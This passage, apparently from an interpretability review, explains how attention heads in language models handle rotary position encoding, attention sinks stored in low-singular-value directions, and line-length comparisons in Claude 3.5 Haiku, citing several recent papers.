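The dot product depends on the two positions only through their distance $i-j$, because rotating both vectors by the same angle leaves it unchanged. So a head has a different effective QK matrix at every distance. Each of these matrices has a rank of at most the head dimension, and they all read from the same pair of subspaces. The distance changes only how directions on the query side pair with directions on the key side.

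A head that matches a name should give it a similar score whether it is 3 tokens back or 13. Franco and colleagues tested how a head could do this by adding rotary encoding to their toy model. The head had ten dimensions, which the encoding rotated in five pairs, and the texts had 16 positions. For a match with strength 1 at distance zero, the last column of the table gives the lowest strength at any distance up to 15 tokens.

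| Rotation per token, in radians | Tokens per full turn | Lowest value within 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 6.3 | −0.99 |
| 0.398 | 15.8 | −1.00 |
| 0.158 | 39.7 | −0.72 |
| 0.063 | 100 | 0.58 |
| 0.025 | 251 | 0.93 |

The head was trained to respond to three feature pairs regardless of distance, and to a fourth whose target score rose and fell with distance at the second rotation speed in the table. After training, the first three pairs were in the three slowest bands, and the fourth was in the band that rotates at that second speed. All four lined up with singular vectors of $\Omega^{(0)}$, the matrix for distance zero.

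This result is encouraging, but the experiment used positional features with a speed that the head could produce exactly. Attending to only the previous token would be harder, because the head would have to combine several speeds to get a sharp peak. The third band also works poorly for a position-free feature, because the score from a match there turns negative when the tokens are more than about ten tokens apart.

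A separate matrix for every distance is inconvenient for someone tracing a circuit, so ACC++ moves the rotation into the tokens. For the query token, Franco and colleagues compute

$$x_i' = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q\, x_i,$$

where $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$. In words, they compute the query, rotate it, and then find a residual-stream vector that would have produced the rotated query directly. They do the same for the key token. Because $W_Q W_Q^{+}$ is the identity when $W_Q$ has full rank, the score is exactly $x_i'^\top \Omega\, x_j'$. Each head now has one QK matrix and needs only one singular value decomposition.

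The position dependence remains, but it is now in the adjusted tokens. A fixed singular vector corresponds to one direction in the adjusted token $x_i'$, but to a different direction in the model's actual token at each position. Moving both tokens ten positions later, with their vectors otherwise unchanged, leaves the score the same but can redistribute it among the 64 terms. The older approach, with one matrix per distance, avoids this problem but needs a new decomposition for each distance. Researchers who use ACC++ to check whether a head reuses the same directions should therefore also check whether the result holds when they add text at the beginning of the prompt.

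With rotary encoding, the subspace a head tests can depend on where the tokens are. This limits the idea that each feature has a single tested subspace, but it doesn't refute the claim that heads test for low-dimensional subspaces.

### Where attention rests

Researchers call the first token an attention sink when heads attend to it for lack of a useful match. According to Franco and Crovella's 2025 poster, the control signals behind this behavior on the IOI task are on the key side in GPT-2 small and on the query side in Gemma-2 2B.

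An earlier study of LLaMA 2, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024), found where such a signal can be stored. It decomposed the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into scores for the next word. The 5% of directions with the smallest singular values (256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model) have very little direct effect on those scores. Cancedda calls these directions "dark" because standard tools that interpret a vector by its effect on the next word would barely detect them.

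In that model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very large vector into the first token, almost all of it in the dark directions, and the vector stays there until the last few layers. Heads attend to the first token when there is no other useful token to attend to. Using the dark directions makes sense because a head copies something from any token it attends to, and in these cases the copy should affect the next-word prediction as little as possible.

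Removing the dark directions from every token greatly increased the model's errors, but this could have been because they contained information about the text. Cancedda therefore swapped the dark components of tokens at the same position in different texts. The first token is always the same special marker, so the swap left it unchanged and scrambled the rest. After the swap, the dark directions no longer stood out as important. Removing them from the first token alone caused the large increase in errors again. As long as the dark directions were kept, removing a quarter of the model's directions after layer 12 raised its average loss only modestly, from 2.47 to 2.74.

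Cancedda did not study GPT-2 or Gemma, so the dark signals and Franco and Crovella's control signals may not be the same thing, but later work also finds that sinks need few dimensions. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that a few neurons make the first token's vector collapse into one fixed direction after normalization, and that some heads' weights favor queries that align with the resulting key. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sink keys often occupy only one or two dimensions. Ordinary queries lie closer to the sink key than to other tokens' keys in heads that use a sink, and the reverse is true in heads that don't.

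In models that process both images and text, *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) blocked attention to the sink and copied its key to another token. That token then received much more attention in all four models tested. Copying the sink's value, which determines what a head carries over, had almost no effect. As expected from a single singular vector pair, queries were attracted when they projected positively onto the key's direction and repelled when they projected negatively.

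Some sinks may not involve a positive match. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) points out that the first token's key is unusually short in models with rotary encoding, so its scores are close to zero. If the other keys usually get negative scores, the first token's score will usually be the highest. For example, if the first token scores 0 and every other token scores −40, dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ leaves a gap of 5, and the first token gets about 148 times as much attention as any other. The head would then be testing the other tokens, and the first token would get most of the attention when none of them matched.

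Attention sinks fit the claim's low-dimensional geometry better than almost any other case, but their subspace does not represent a concept from the text. It marks a token that heads can attend to when no other token is relevant. Finding that a head tests for a small subspace is therefore not by itself evidence that the subspace represents a meaningful feature. A method that labels directions by their strongest examples could label this one "the beginning of a text" and miss its function.

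However, a token that looks like a sink can carry information the model needs. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a small trained model that had to pass information from one token to all the others. Both layers put over 90% of their attention on that token, so it would look like a sink on an attention map, but the model needed the token's content. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also argues that sinks are informative, because zeroing the largest dimension of their keys reduced both attention to them and performance on two benchmarks. This is weaker evidence, since the models may have done worse because they lost a default target for attention, rather than useful information about the input.

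### Comparing quantities

Text in emails and source code often has a maximum line length, and a language model has to predict where each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model has to count the characters on the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

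The model's average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance of these averages. A single direction that gets stronger as the line gets longer therefore doesn't seem to fully describe how the model represents the count, although a linear probe could predict it very accurately, with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

A head can use a curve like this to make a comparison that would be impossible with a single direction. If one number represented the count $c$ and another the line width $w$, a head's score would be proportional to $c \times w$. It would rise with both and have no peak where they are nearly equal. Now put each quantity on a circle, at an angle of $\theta$ per character, and let the QK matrix rotate one circle relative to the other by $\theta\delta$. The score becomes

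$$s = \cos\big(\theta\,(w - c - \delta)\big),$$

which is highest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain. With $\delta = 5$, the same head responds most strongly to a count of 45 on a 50-character line and to a count of 115 on a 120-character line. Two dimensions give a broad peak, though. At 2 degrees per character, being wrong by five characters lowers the score only from 1 to 0.98. The additional dimensions allow the curve to bend more sharply, so that nearby counts are easier to tell apart.

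Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights make this kind of comparison. They trained probes for every character count and every line width and compared the two sets of probe vectors. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a line width of the same value had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After passing through a boundary head's query and key weights, the best-matching vectors had a cosine similarity of nearly 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

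Interventions confirmed that the model uses the count. Deleting the count's subspace increased the loss mainly where the next token was a line break. Changing the count in only the six dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, changed whether the model ended the line. These edits could affect every later component, so they don't isolate what the boundary heads read. The evidence for the heads' role comes from their weights and from their attention to the previous line break, which peaks when a particular number of characters remain.

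The six dimensions also describe the count's representation, not how many singular vector pairs a boundary head uses. As with the circle of weekdays, counting those pairs could show that the head uses a small subspace, but labeling each pair separately would not explain what the head compares.

The line-breaking heads extend the claim from detecting features to measuring the difference between two quantities. A single head doesn't measure this difference well. For example, one boundary head gives similar outputs when five characters remain and when 17 remain. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets. Each head's output lies almost along a line, and the sum of the outputs forms a curve in two dimensions that separates the different numbers of characters remaining.
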